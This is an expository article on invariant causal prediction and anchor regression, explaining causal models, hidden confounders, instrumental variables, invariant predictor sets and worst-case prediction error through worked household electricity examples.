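# Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression: their guarantees, and why these do not extend to deep representation learning

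## Prediction, causes and data from several environments

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression are statistical methods for data from more than one setting, such as several hospitals or the same factory before and after a refit. Both rest on the observation that some relations between variables hold across settings while others do not. Ordinary regression averages over the differences between settings, whereas these methods make use of them. Invariant causal prediction looks for the causes of a chosen quantity, and anchor regression looks for a prediction rule whose errors stay limited when conditions change in certain ways. Each method has a mathematical guarantee. Machine-learning researchers have since tried to apply the idea to neural networks, where such guarantees are much harder to obtain.

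Regression predicts one variable, the target, from others, the predictors, by fitting a formula to past cases. Suppose a landlord wants to estimate tenants' electricity use from their bills. In a town where a kilowatt-hour costs 25 cents, a regression of use on the bill gives about 4 kilowatt-hours per dollar, with tiny errors. In the next town, the price is 50 cents. A household that uses 400 kilowatt-hours pays 200 dollars, but the formula predicts that it uses 800. More data from the first town would not have helped, because the formula described that town correctly. A formula based on what drives consumption, such as the thermostat setting, would have fitted the first town less closely, but its estimates would not have doubled because of the new price.

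The two towns are two environments, meaning settings in which someone collected data and whose distributions may differ. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives as examples ten countries and an economic record divided into blocks of consecutive time points. The environments of interest usually include some that nobody has observed yet, such as other countries or next year's economy. The analyst has to know which cases come from the same environment, but need not know what made the environments differ. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, count this as a practical advantage, because it is often hard to specify what a change of environment did.

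Many predictions don't require knowledge of causes. As Weichwald and Peters (2020) point out in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, to diagnose Alzheimer's disease early from brain scans, it is enough to know how probable the disease is given the scan. To slow the disease by training or brain stimulation, one has to know what drives it. The landlord's problem lies between these cases, because the landlord wants only a prediction, but for a town where something has changed.

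### Equations, arrows and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term standing for everything left out. The equations run in one direction: the right-hand side produces the left. For the households, let H be the hours someone spends at home, X the thermostat setting, Y the electricity use and B the bill, all as deviations from the first town's averages and in convenient units:

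H = N₁;  X = H + N₂;  Y = X + 5H + N₃;  B = pY + N₄.

The noise terms N are independent standard normal variables, and p is the price. The equations for H, X and Y are an example from Weichwald and Peters with the variables renamed. People who are at home more set the thermostat higher and also cook, wash and leave lights on, so H affects Y in two ways.

The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows run from H to X, from H to Y, from X to Y and from Y to B. The parents of Y are its direct causes, X and H. Its descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others, and here the only one is the bill, B.

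An intervention changes the equation of one or more variables and leaves the other equations as they were. It can take several forms:

- Fixing a value. The landlord locks every thermostat at the setting a, so that X = a replaces the old equation. The arrow from H to X disappears. Causal theorists write this do(X := a).
- Shifting. A new factory default adds an amount s to every setting: X = H + N₂ + s. The arrow from H stays, and the added amount passes on to everything that X affects, so that average use rises by s and the average bill by ps.
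- Changing the noise. In a town with many makes of thermostat the settings scatter more, and the variance of N₂ is 4 instead of 1.

Doubling the price is also an intervention, on the equation for B. None of these changes alters the equation for Y. Better insulation would, because it changes how much electricity each degree of warmth requires, and no method could then rely on the old relation between X and Y.

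Fixing a variable's value is different from observing it. Average use is 3.5a among households that choose the setting X = a, but only a if the landlord locks all thermostats at a. The difference comes from H, because people who choose a high setting are probably at home a lot. H averages a/2 in households that choose X = a, which adds 5 × a/2 = 2.5a to their average use. Locking the thermostats doesn't change how much people are at home, so it doesn't add this 2.5a.

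### Least squares and the hidden confounder

Least squares is the usual way to fit a regression. It picks the coefficients that make the average squared difference between predicted and actual values as small as possible. With unlimited data from one environment, that average becomes the expected squared error, which statisticians call the risk. For a single predictor with coefficient b, and variables with mean zero, the risk is

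E[(Y − bX)²] = var(Y) − 2b·cov(X, Y) + b²·var(X),

and it is smallest at b = cov(X, Y)/var(X). Among the households the covariance is 7 and the variance of X is 2, which gives 3.5. No other multiple of X predicts use better in the first town.

As an estimate of what the thermostat does, 3.5 is badly wrong. The equation for Y has the coefficient 1. If the landlord has no record of H, then H is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both a predictor and the target. Least squares has only X to work with and credits it with part of the work of H. Put the equation for Y into the covariance and the size of the error appears:

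b = 1 + 5·cov(X, H)/var(X) = 1 + 5/var(X).

The added term does not shrink as the sample grows, and it varies from town to town. In a town where the settings vary more, so that N₂ has variance 4, var(X) is 5 and least squares gives 2. In a town where the landlord assigns the settings at random, their covariance with H is zero and least squares gives 1. The equation for Y is the same in all three cases. So the regression of a target on one of its true causes can change between environments if the regression leaves out another cause.

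If H is recorded, a regression of Y on X and H returns the coefficients 1 and 5 in all of these towns. But if the bill is added as a predictor, least squares will give it most of the weight, because the bill follows use so closely, and the formula will fail again when the price changes. We therefore can't tell whether a variable belongs in a formula for other towns by checking whether it lowers the error in the data at hand.

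### Instruments

If H is unrecorded and the landlord cannot assign thermostat settings, we can still recover the coefficient 1 with an instrument, a variable that affects the target only through the predictors and is independent of the hidden confounders. For example, the landlord could send a letter to a random half of the households, asking them to turn the heating down. We set Z = 1 for the households that get the letter. If it lowers their average setting by one unit, the equation for X becomes X = H + N₂ − Z.

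The letters were assigned at random, so hours at home average the same in both groups, and any difference in average use must come from the thermostat. The average setting and average use are both lower by 1 in the group with letters. The ratio of these differences, 1, is the effect of one unit of X. Ordinary least squares on the same households would still give about 3.2.

Two-stage least squares turns this reasoning into a general recipe. The first stage regresses the predictor X on the instrument Z and keeps the fitted values, that is, the part of X that Z accounts for. The second stage regresses Y on these fitted values in place of X. For one instrument and one predictor the answer is cov(Z, Y)/cov(Z, X). To see why it works, write β for the true coefficient and take the covariance of Z with both sides of the equation for Y:

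cov(Z, Y) = β·cov(Z, X) + cov(Z, 5H + N₃).

The last term is zero by the definition of an instrument, so division gives β. With several predictors, the method needs at least as many instruments.

The method loses precision because its second stage uses only the part of the variance of X that the letter explains, which is a ninth in the example. If an instrument hardly changes the predictor, the denominator is nearly zero and the estimate is erratic. The method also assumes that the letter affects the outcome only through X, which data cannot confirm in this simple case. If the letter also prompts people to switch off lights, saving another half unit, the ratio becomes 1.5, and data from more households would not reveal the mistake. Anchor regression, developed much later, was designed to allow variables of this kind, but it has a more modest aim.

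The first known use of an instrument is in a 1928 book on tariffs by the economist Philip G. Wright. The method got its name in the 1940s, when econometricians rediscovered it. Aldrich's *Reiersøl, Geary and the Idea of Instrumental Variables* reports Reiersøl's account that he had the idea in 1941 and Geary had it independently in 1943. Both were working on a different problem, predictors measured with error.

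### Autonomy, modularity and the turn of 2016

Econometrics also produced the concept of autonomy, the idea that some relations are more robust than others because of what underlies them. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, traces it to the economist Ragnar Frisch around 1930. Trygve Haavelmo gave its best-known illustration in 1944. Testing a car on a flat, dry road can reveal an accurate relation between throttle position and top speed, but that relation fails when the road turns uphill or part of the engine wears. The laws of friction and thermodynamics hold regardless. In Haavelmo's sense, a relation is more autonomous the wider the range of changes it would survive. He distinguished this from persistence in past data, because a fragile relation can look steady for years if nothing disturbs it.

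A year earlier, Haavelmo had also worked out what the coefficients of such equations mean. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) explains his argument with two simultaneous equations, y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂. The coefficient a describes an experiment in which someone controls x and observes y, and the term ax is not the average of y among cases with a given x. To predict the effect of a policy that holds income constant, Haavelmo changed the equation for income and kept the others. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this by deleting the equation, which led to the do-notation above. Pearl recounts that an economist and a statistician still disagreed in 1992 about whether a coefficient like a means anything, and both quoted Haavelmo.

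John Aldrich's 1989 article on autonomy, which statisticians still cite, gathers the early history and argues that autonomous relations are likely to be more stable than others. Pearl calls the corresponding property of a causal model modularity, meaning that one can replace any one equation and leave the rest intact. This is an assumption about the world, and some philosophers deny that it holds in general. Cartwright, in *Modularity*, argues that causal systems differ and that what is characteristic of one need not be characteristic of all. In the household example, modularity might fail if a utility raises its price and sends out advice on saving energy in the same week, because the equations for B and for Y would then change together. Pearl replies to such cases that the analyst should include the side effects in the description of the intervention. That is fair advice to someone who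 already has the model, but it is less useful to someone still trying to find out what causes what.

For most of this history, researchers reasoned from causes to stability. If they had the right causal model, they could tell which relations would survive an intervention. Haavelmo thought that nobody could find the autonomous relations by calculation, and called for factual knowledge and intuition. A few economists, however, considered reasoning from stability to causes. A criterion credited to Herbert Simon's 1953 work takes the true causal order to be the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Peters and colleagues added a statistical procedure, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2016. The procedure tests which sets of predictors keep a stable relation to the target across the environments, and infers causes from the sets that pass, with a known limit on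 the chance of naming a false cause. Bühlmann suggests that this step came so late because invariance is much easier to establish with large modern data sets.

The idea of stable relations leads to two aims, which can require different slopes. The first is to identify the causes of the target, and this is the aim of invariant causal prediction. For that purpose the thermostat's coefficient is 1, and a slope of 3.5 is an error however well it predicts. The second is to predict well after a change, and the best slope then depends on how large the change will be. In the first town, the slope of 3.5 has an expected squared error of 13.5, against 26 for the causal slope. If every thermostat shifts by two units, the error of the slope of 3.5 rises to 38.5, while that of the causal slope stays at 26. A slope of 2 does better than both after that shift, with an error of 22, although it is neither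 the best fit to the first town nor the causal effect. Anchor regression aims for this kind of compromise.

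## Invariant predictors and worst-case error

Invariant causal prediction needs an exact definition of a relation that stays the same across environments. Let S be a set of predictors and X_S their values. S is an invariant set if the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment considered:

P_e(Y | X_S = x) = P_f(Y | X_S = x) for all environments e and f and all values x.

An equivalent form treats the environment as a random label E and requires Y to be independent of E given X_S. Once X_S is known, the environment provides no further information about Y. The empty set is also a candidate for S, and it is invariant if Y has the same distribution in every environment.

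Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that the comparison makes sense only at values x that occur in both environments. If nobody in the landlord's second town heats above 20 degrees, the data contain no evidence on whether the relation at 25 degrees is the same there. For linear models, Peters and colleagues define S as invariant if a single set of coefficients γ gives Y = γ·X_S + ε in every environment, where the error ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of X_S.

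### One cause and one effect

Take a model in which Y has one cause and one effect:

X₁ = N₁;  Y = X₁ + N_Y;  X₂ = Y + N₂.

The noise terms are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is the only descendant of Y. Suppose that in a second environment the variance of X₁ is 4 instead of 1, and nothing else differs. The four candidate sets are the empty set, {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}.

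The empty set is not invariant, because the variance of Y rises from 2 in the first environment to 5 in the second. {X₂} is not invariant either, because the regression coefficient of Y on X₂ is var(Y)/(var(Y) + 1), which rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The coefficient rises because the noise in X₂ is smaller relative to the variance of Y in the second environment.

{X₁} is invariant because, given X₁ = x, the target is x + N_Y, which is normal with mean x and variance 1 in both environments. {X₁, X₂} is also invariant, although X₂ is an effect of Y. X₂ measures the target with an error of variance 1, and the target also has variance 1 around X₁, so X₁ and X₂ get equal weight. The best prediction is (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an error variance of 1/2. Neither the weights nor the error variance depends on the variance of X₁.

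The best weights depend on the variance v of N₂, the noise in X₂. They are v/(1 + v) on X₁ and 1/(1 + v) on X₂. Raising v from 1 to 2.5 lowers the weight on X₂ from 1/2 to 2/7, so {X₁, X₂} is no longer invariant. The table compares the original environment with three others.

| Set | Variance of X₁ rises to 4 | Noise variance of X₂ rises to 2.5 | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | not invariant | invariant | not invariant |
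| {X₁} | invariant | invariant | invariant |
| {X₂} | not invariant | not invariant | not invariant |
| {X₁, X₂} | invariant | not invariant | not invariant |

When both variances change, the coefficient on X₂ alone is 5/7.5 = 2/3, as before. An analyst who compared only coefficients would therefore accept {X₂} as invariant. But the variance of Y around the regression line is 2/3 in the original environment and 5/3 in the new one, so the distribution of Y given X₂ has changed even though its mean has not. As Patel notes, requiring equal conditional means is strictly weaker than requiring invariance. Invariant risk minimization, the method for neural networks discussed later, is based on this weaker requirement.

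### Equal distributions and equal errors

Invariance is easy to confuse with a feature having the same distribution in every environment. The set {X₁} is invariant even though the variance of X₁ goes from 1 to 4. Conversely, a feature can have the same distribution in every environment without being invariant. Suppose that the variance of X₁ stays at 1 but some environment reverses the sign in the last equation, so that X₂ = −Y + N₂. X₂ still has the same distribution, with mean zero and variance 3, but its coefficient for predicting Y changes from 2/3 to −2/3.

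The other property is that a predictor has the same error in every environment. Predicting Y by X₂ itself, with a coefficient of 1, gives the error Y − X₂ = −N₂, which has variance 1 however much X₁ varies. Predicting from the true cause also gives an error with variance 1, so X₂ is equally stable by this measure. But {X₂} is not invariant. When X₂ is high, N₂ tends to be high too, so the prediction tends to be too high. Shrinking the prediction towards zero would improve it in each environment, but the best coefficient is 2/3 in one and 5/6 in the other. Peters and colleagues' requirement that the error be independent of X_S excludes this case.

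Invariance also does not guarantee equal errors across environments when the noise can depend on the predictors. If Y = X₁ + X₁·N_Y, then Y given X₁ has the same distribution in every environment, but the expected squared error of the best prediction equals the variance of X₁, which rises from 1 to 4.

### Why the parents are invariant

The invariance of {X₁} in all three comparisons illustrates a general fact, which is that the target's parents are an invariant set if the environments do not change the target's own equation. Let that equation be Y = f(X_PA, N_Y), where X_PA are the parents and N_Y is noise independent of them. Suppose that the environments may change any other equation, but not f or the distribution of N_Y. Then, given X_PA = x, the target is f(x, N_Y), and its distribution is the same in every environment because it depends only on f, x and the distribution of N_Y.

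The proof uses the fact that N_Y is independent of the parents, which holds because N_Y does not enter the equations that generate them. An intervention on a parent preserves this independence as long as the new values don't depend on N_Y. The proof also requires data on all the parents. Without a record of the hours at home, the landlord's slope for the thermostat differed from town to town. Relevant variables are often missing. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes this to privacy constraints, measurement errors and limits on data collection, and notes that the loss is worse if a missing variable is a confounder.

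Indirect causes of Y may not form an invariant set, even when its direct causes do. Suppose X₁ = W + N₁ and W affects Y only through X₁. If the variance of N₁ differs between environments, the spread of Y given W also differs, so {W} is not invariant. If the environment acts on Y directly, the set of direct causes is not invariant either. Bühlmann notes that no set is invariant in this case, assuming that effects do not cancel exactly.

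### Which other sets are invariant

Invariance does not single out the parents, as {X₁, X₂} has already shown. More generally, in a structural causal model without hidden confounders, Y is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Once we condition on the parents, also conditioning on a variable that Y does not affect (perhaps the weather or a neighbour's thermostat) does not change the distribution of Y. Every set that contains all the parents and no descendant of Y is therefore invariant, however the environments differ, provided they do not change the equation for Y.

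Whether any further sets are invariant depends on the environments. Patel separates two conditions that researchers often combine in the phrase "sufficiently diverse".

- Parent activation. For every set that lacks a parent, the distribution of Y given that set must differ between some pair of environments. It is enough that, for each parent, some environment changes the distribution of that parent given the other parents, and that the change gets through to Y.
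- Descendant activation. The same must hold for every set that contains a descendant of Y. Barring exact cancellations, it is enough that for each descendant some environment changes an equation on a path from Y to it.

Under both conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all parents of Y and none of its descendants. The set of parents is therefore the unique minimal invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets.

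The table shows an example of each condition failing. If only the variance of X₁ changes, the step from Y to X₂ is the same in every environment, so descendant activation fails and {X₁, X₂} is invariant. If only the noise in X₂ changes, the distribution of the parent X₁ stays the same, so parent activation fails and the empty set is invariant. If both change, {X₁} is the only invariant set.

Ordinary models can violate the requirement that a change in a parent affects Y. For example, if Y levels off at high values, as a heater's consumption does at full power, an environment where one parent pushes Y to that level hides any change in the other parents. Patel simulated weaker parent activation and measured the overlap between the true parents and the variables common to all accepted sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap fell from 0.41 where the requirement held to 0.15 where it held weakly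 and 0.03 where it failed. In the last case the procedure returned close to the empty set, which is not a false answer.

The two conditions come close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, because they amount to requiring that all the unwanted sets fail. They are mainly useful for diagnosis. An analyst who suspects that an experiment disturbed the causes of Y but none of Y's effects knows which kind of wrong set to expect. But the analyst cannot fully verify the conditions, because no data can rule out every cancellation.

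### From invariance to robustness

The parents also have a special role in prediction, which one can derive without mentioning invariance at all. The worst-case risk of a predictor is its largest expected squared error over a stated class of distributions. Let Y = β·X + N_Y, where β is zero for every variable that is not a parent. Let the class consist of all interventions that fix every predictor at some value, however extreme, and leave the equation for Y alone. If an intervention sets X = a, a predictor with coefficients b has the error

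E[(Y − b·X)²] = ((β − b)·a)² + var(N_Y).

The error has no term for the correlation between X and N_Y because X is constant under the intervention. With b = β, the error is var(N_Y) under every intervention. With any other b, the intervention a = t(β − b) makes the first term t²|β − b|⁴, which grows without limit as t does. The causal coefficients are therefore the only ones with a finite worst-case error.

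Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, stated this uniqueness result for linear models. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, extended it to nonlinear models by almost the same argument. If a function differs from the causal function at some point a, then its mean squared error when the predictors are fixed at a exceeds var(N_Y) by the square of the difference. The nonlinear result is weaker in one respect, because a wrong curve may stay close to the right one everywhere and have only slightly higher worst-case risk, while the errors from a wrong slope grow without limit away from the data.

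Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, connected invariant sets to worst-case risk. They considered the class of all distributions in which Y given X_S has the same distribution as in the training data, subject to a technical condition on densities. They proved that the best predictor based on X_S alone, the mean of Y given X_S, has the lowest worst-case risk over this class, even among predictors that use the other variables.

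Given a competing predictor f and a distribution Q in the class, the proof constructs a second distribution P that keeps the joint distribution of X_S and Y from Q but draws all other input variables independently of them. P is also in the class, because the distribution of Y given X_S has not changed. Under P the other variables give no information about Y beyond what X_S gives, so f can do no better than the invariant predictor, which uses only X_S. The invariant predictor has the same error under P as under Q, because its error depends only on the joint distribution of X_S and Y. The error of f under P is therefore at least the error of the invariant predictor under Q. Since this holds for every Q in the class, the worst-case error of f is at least that of the invariant predictor.

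In the example with S = {X₁}, the construction produces an environment in which X₂ still has variance 3 but is unrelated to Y. There, the prediction (X₁ + X₂)/2 has an error of 2, compared with 1 for X₁ alone.

This theorem holds for any invariant set, not only the parents. For {X₁, X₂}, it implies that (X₁ + X₂)/2 is optimal, with an error of 1/2, over all distributions in which Y given both variables stays the same. Choosing between the two predictors therefore means choosing which changes to guard against. If the environments in the data differ only in the variance of X₁, both sets are invariant and the data cannot be used to tell whether X₂ will remain reliable. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that invariance can be tested among the training environments but must be assumed for a new one, and they believe that nothing of substance about prediction in unseen environments can be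 proved without a similar assumption. Their method picks the invariant set that predicts best on held-out data, here {X₁, X₂}, while invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables common to all invariant sets, here X₁.

### What the causal predictor costs

The causal coefficients protect against arbitrarily strong interventions, but Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) note in *Anchor regression* that on the training distribution these coefficients can never beat least squares and may do much worse. In the example, when N₂ has variance v, the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is (N_Y − N₂)/2, so its expected square is (1 + v)/4. The expected squared error of the causal predictor X₁ is always 1. In training, where v = 1, ignoring X₂ therefore doubles the expected squared error from 1/2 to 1. The causal predictor has the smaller error only if v exceeds 3, three times its training value.

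Suppose v is known never to exceed a bound V. Then weights of V/(1 + V) on X₁ and 1/(1 + V) on X₂ give the lowest worst-case error, V/(1 + V), which is less than 1 for every finite V. For V = 3, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the worst-case error is 3/4. The best predictor approaches the causal predictor only as V goes to infinity. Anchor regression similarly minimizes worst-case error over shifts of bounded size.

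The advantage of a compromise depends on the bound on v, however. The predictor with weights 3/4 and 1/4 has an error of (9 + v)/16, which exceeds 1 when v exceeds 7. More generally, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the best predictor for a stated class of interventions on the predictors has a worst-case error no higher than the causal predictor's, over that class or any part of it. Over a class that includes other interventions, its worst-case error may be higher.

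Worst cases may also be rare, and a user might care more about the average error over future environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied this for a model like the one here, with X₂ = gY + N₂ and a coefficient g that each environment draws at random. If g has mean zero, least squares on the pooled data is never better on average over new environments than the invariant predictor. If g has some other mean, the invariant predictor is sure to do better only when g varies enough. For instance, suppose g has mean 1 and variance s², and X₁ has variance 1 in every environment. The predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2, which is best at g = 1, then has an average error of (1 + s²)/2. The invariant predictor does better only if s² is greater than 1, in which case X₂ quite commonly has no relation to Y or a reversed one.

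### Shifts in the target or in a hidden confounder

The interventions considered so far do not change the equation for Y or any hidden confounders. Without this restriction, the causal predictor is no longer guaranteed to minimize worst-case error, however strong the interventions are.

Suppose first that an environment adds an amount s to Y itself, so that Y = X₁ + N_Y + s. The causal predictor X₁ does not change with s, so its expected squared error is 1 + s². The effect X₂ shifts with Y, so using it as the prediction still gives the error −N₂, whose expected square is 1 for every s. The effect is therefore the safe predictor against arbitrarily strong shifts in Y, while the cause has unbounded worst-case risk.

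A shift in a hidden confounder has a similar result. In the household example, with X = H + N₂ and Y = X + 5H + N₃, suppose a lockdown raises everyone's unrecorded hours at home, H, by t. A prediction bX then has the expected squared error

(6 − b)²(1 + t²) + (1 − b)² + 1.

The error is 26 + 25t² for the causal slope of 1 and 13.5 + 6.25t² for the least-squares slope of 3.5, so the advantage that least squares had in the first town grows with the shift. Only a slope of 6 has a bounded error, because an extra hour at home raises the thermostat setting by one unit and electricity use by six. Its error is 26 for every t. A slope of 6 is therefore the robust choice for forecasts under lockdowns, although the thermostat's own effect is 1.

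Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulate data in which a hidden confounder H shifts by varying amounts. They compare predictions from the true direct effect of X on Y, supplied by an oracle, with those from predictors fitted to unshifted data. Least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 both predict better than the true effect at every size of shift. The true effect is stable under interventions on X, but they describe this as a trade-off against stability under interventions on H or Y.

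### Confounding and nonlinear relations

A hidden confounder can also weaken the case for the causal predictor when it does not itself shift. Christiansen and colleagues analyse this for a target of the form Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function, which need not be linear, and ξ combines the noise with the influence of the confounder H. Under an intervention i on the predictors, any other function g has the risk

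E_i[(Y − g(X))²] = E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + var(ξ) + 2·E_i[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))].

The last term can be negative, in which case g may have a lower risk than f. This is how least squares does better than the causal slope in the landlord's first town, where the thermostat setting helps predict the hours at home. The term vanishes if the intervention makes X independent of H, as assigning the thermostat settings at random would. The risk of g is then at least var(ξ), which is the risk of f under every intervention. So f minimizes the worst-case risk if the class contains even one intervention that removes the confounding. Among linear functions, f is the unique minimizer if the interventions make X vary without limit in every direction, even if they all preserve the confounding. The class of all shifts in X satisfies this condition.

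If neither condition holds, the best predictor may differ from f, but not by an arbitrary amount. Any g with a worst-case risk no higher than that of f satisfies

E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ 4·var(ξ)

under every intervention in the class. The reason is that Y is within a root-mean-square distance of √var(ξ) of f(X), and within the same distance of g(X), so the two functions can be at most twice that far apart. With strong confounding the bound is loose. In the household example it is 4 × 26 = 104.

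These results describe the best predictor for someone who knows the true model. To find it from training data, one needs further conditions, which Christiansen and colleagues set out for interventions on X:

- The interventions must be of a suitable kind. Either all of them leave the way H enters X as it was, as shifts do, or at least one removes the confounding.
- The training data must determine f over the range of X that they cover. An instrument can make this possible. With a single confounded predictor in a linear model with normal noise, and no instrument, the data generally do not determine f.
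- If interventions can move X outside that range, the values of f inside it must determine f everywhere.

The condition on the kind of intervention matters even in linear models. Christiansen and colleagues construct an example in which the interventions replace X by a multiple of the hidden confounder. The observed data do not determine how much Y changes per unit of the confounder, so models that fit these data equally well can imply different outcomes under the interventions. For any slope except the causal one, there is a model that fits the data and under which the slope's worst-case risk exceeds the best attainable by an arbitrarily large amount.

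The condition on the range matters for nonlinear models because two curves that agree on an interval can differ outside it, which is impossible for straight lines. Suppose that all thermostats in the data are set between 18 and 22 degrees and that use rises steadily over this range. A line that continues upwards fits these data perfectly, and so does a curve that flattens at 24 degrees, where the radiators reach their capacity. If next year's settings go up to 26, the two give different predictions, and one cannot tell from the data which is right, even if the data identify the causal function exactly between 18 and 22. One therefore has to restrict the possible curves in advance. Christiansen and colleagues do this in their method by assuming that the function continues in a straight line beyond the range of the data.

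## How invariant causal prediction works and what it guarantees

With unlimited data, an analyst could identify which sets of predictors are invariant and keep the variables common to all of them. In a finite sample, regression coefficients differ slightly between environments even when the underlying relation is the same. Invariant causal prediction therefore uses a statistical test to decide whether a set is invariant, and its guarantee allows for the chance that the test is wrong.

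A test has level α if it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, often set to 5%. Its p-value is the smallest level at which it would reject the hypothesis on the observed data. A set is accepted if the test does not reject the hypothesis that it is invariant. Acceptance doesn't prove invariance, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

### The procedure

Peters and colleagues give the procedure in three steps.

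1. For every subset S of the p predictors, including the empty set, test at level α the hypothesis that S is invariant.
2. Report the variables that belong to all accepted sets. This reported set is written Ŝ.
3. For each accepted set, compute a confidence region for its regression coefficients at level 1 − α, with a zero for every variable outside the set. Report the union of these regions.

Step 3 uses the pooled data from all environments, which is legitimate for an invariant set.

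In the earlier model, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If the variance of X₁ rises to 4 in the second environment, then with large samples the tests accept only {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so the procedure correctly reports X₁. The coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0 for {X₁}, and 1/2 and 1/2 for {X₁, X₂}. The interval for X₁ therefore runs from about 1/2 to 1 and excludes zero, while the interval for X₂ runs from about 0 to 1/2.

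Now suppose only the noise in X₂ changes. The tests reject both sets that contain X₂ and accept {X₁} and the empty set. No variable is in both accepted sets, so the procedure reports nothing, and the interval for X₁ runs from 0 to 1. The distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the data are consistent with none of the predictors causing Y. Disturbing an effect of Y can rule that effect out as a cause, but it provides no evidence for X₁. If both variances change, {X₁} is the only accepted set, and the procedure reports X₁ with a narrow interval around 1.

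### The coverage theorem

Let S* be the set of parents of Y and γ* their coefficients. Suppose that S* is invariant, that the test has level α, and that the confidence region for S* contains γ* with probability at least 1 − α. Peters and colleagues prove that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α,

and that the reported region contains γ* with probability at least 1 − 2α.

Ŝ is the intersection of all accepted sets, so if S* is accepted, every variable in Ŝ belongs to S* and Ŝ contains no false cause. The test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α because S* is invariant. The reported region can miss γ* only if the test rejects S* or the confidence region for S* misses γ*. Each of these has probability at most α, so the reported region misses γ* with probability at most 2α.

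Although running many tests usually calls for a correction, invariant causal prediction needs none for the number of subsets, because the proof uses only the test of S*. With ten predictors there are 1,024 subsets, and if all of them were invariant, tests at the 5% level would wrongly reject about 50. But as long as the test accepts S*, wrongly rejecting other sets cannot bring a false cause into Ŝ, and wrongly accepting them can only make Ŝ smaller. The analyst doesn't know which set is S*, so the test must be valid for any set that could be S*.

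Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, explain in another way why the procedure needs no correction for multiple testing. They define each variable's p-value as the largest p-value among all sets that omit the variable. The procedure reports exactly the variables whose p-value is at most α. If a variable is not a cause, S* omits it, so the variable's p-value is at least as large as that of S*. Any false discovery therefore requires S* to have a p-value of at most α, which happens with probability at most α however many variables there are.

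Wrongly rejecting S* does not always lead to a false discovery. When only the variance of X₁ changes, rejecting {X₁} and accepting {X₁, X₂} would make the output wrongly include X₂ as a cause. But when only X₂ is disturbed, wrongly rejecting {X₁} causes no false discovery if the test accepts the empty set. The actual error rate is therefore often below α.

If the tests reject every set, Peters and colleagues report no causes. Li and Goeman instead report all the variables, following the mathematical convention for an intersection of no sets. The theorem holds either way, because the tests can reject every set only if they reject S*. When they do reject every set, an assumption is often wrong, for instance because an environment changed the equation for Y, and reporting nothing is then much safer.

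The theorem also holds with any other invariant set in place of S*. If only X₂ is disturbed, the empty set is invariant, so Ŝ is empty with probability at least 1 − α at every sample size. More data from the same two environments would not help find X₁.

Intersecting the accepted sets can discard information. Suppose that the only accepted sets are {A} and {B}, perhaps because A and B are so correlated that either can stand in for the other. Their intersection is empty, so the procedure reports no causes, even though at least one of the two is a cause if the test has accepted S*. Li and Goeman generalize this by showing that, with probability at least 1 − α, every group of variables contains at least as many causes as the size of its smallest overlap with an accepted set. The bound holds for all groups at once, so an analyst may choose a group after seeing the data.

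In one simulation, eight of ten predictors were causes, and each of 11 environments had 50 observations. With weak interventions and α = 5%, the original procedure identified 1.37 causes on average, while the lower bound on the number of causes among all ten predictors averaged 3.24. The bound does not show which predictors are the additional causes.

### Two tests for linear models

Peters and colleagues propose two tests, Method I and Method II. Both check whether a set of predictors has the same regression coefficients and residual variance in every environment. This is a weaker requirement than invariance, so a set can pass even if the shape of its error distribution differs between environments. Wrongly accepting such a set may reduce the number of causal predictors the method finds, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

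Method I checks whether each environment fits the predictions from the others. For a set S and an environment e, it runs a least-squares regression on all other environments and uses the result to predict Y in e. Let D be the vector of the n_e prediction errors and σ̂² the residual variance estimated in the other environments. The statistic, due to the economist Gregory Chow in 1960, is

F = DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (n_e·σ̂²), with Σ = I + X_e(X_oᵀX_o)⁻¹X_eᵀ.

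X_e and X_o contain the predictor values in e and in the other environments, each with a column of ones for the intercept. In Σ, the identity matrix I accounts for the noise in the new observations, and the other term accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If S is invariant and the errors are normal, the statistic has an F distribution and is close to 1 in large samples. Method I rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments, which corrects for testing several environments but not for testing several subsets.

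In the example where the variance of X₁ rises to 4, the regression on {X₂} fitted in the original environment has a slope of 2/3 and a residual variance of 2/3. Its expected squared error in the second environment is 1, so the statistic is about 1.5. The statistic is about 2.5 for the empty set and about 1 for {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. With 200 observations per environment and α = 5%, the test rejects values above roughly 1.32, so it rejects the empty set almost always but {X₂} in only about four samples out of five. When the test accepts {X₂}, the procedure usually reports nothing, because {X₁} is usually accepted too and the two sets have no variable in common.

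Method I requires normal errors and inverts a matrix with one row for each observation in the environment. For large samples, Peters and colleagues suggest using a random subsample of a few hundred observations.

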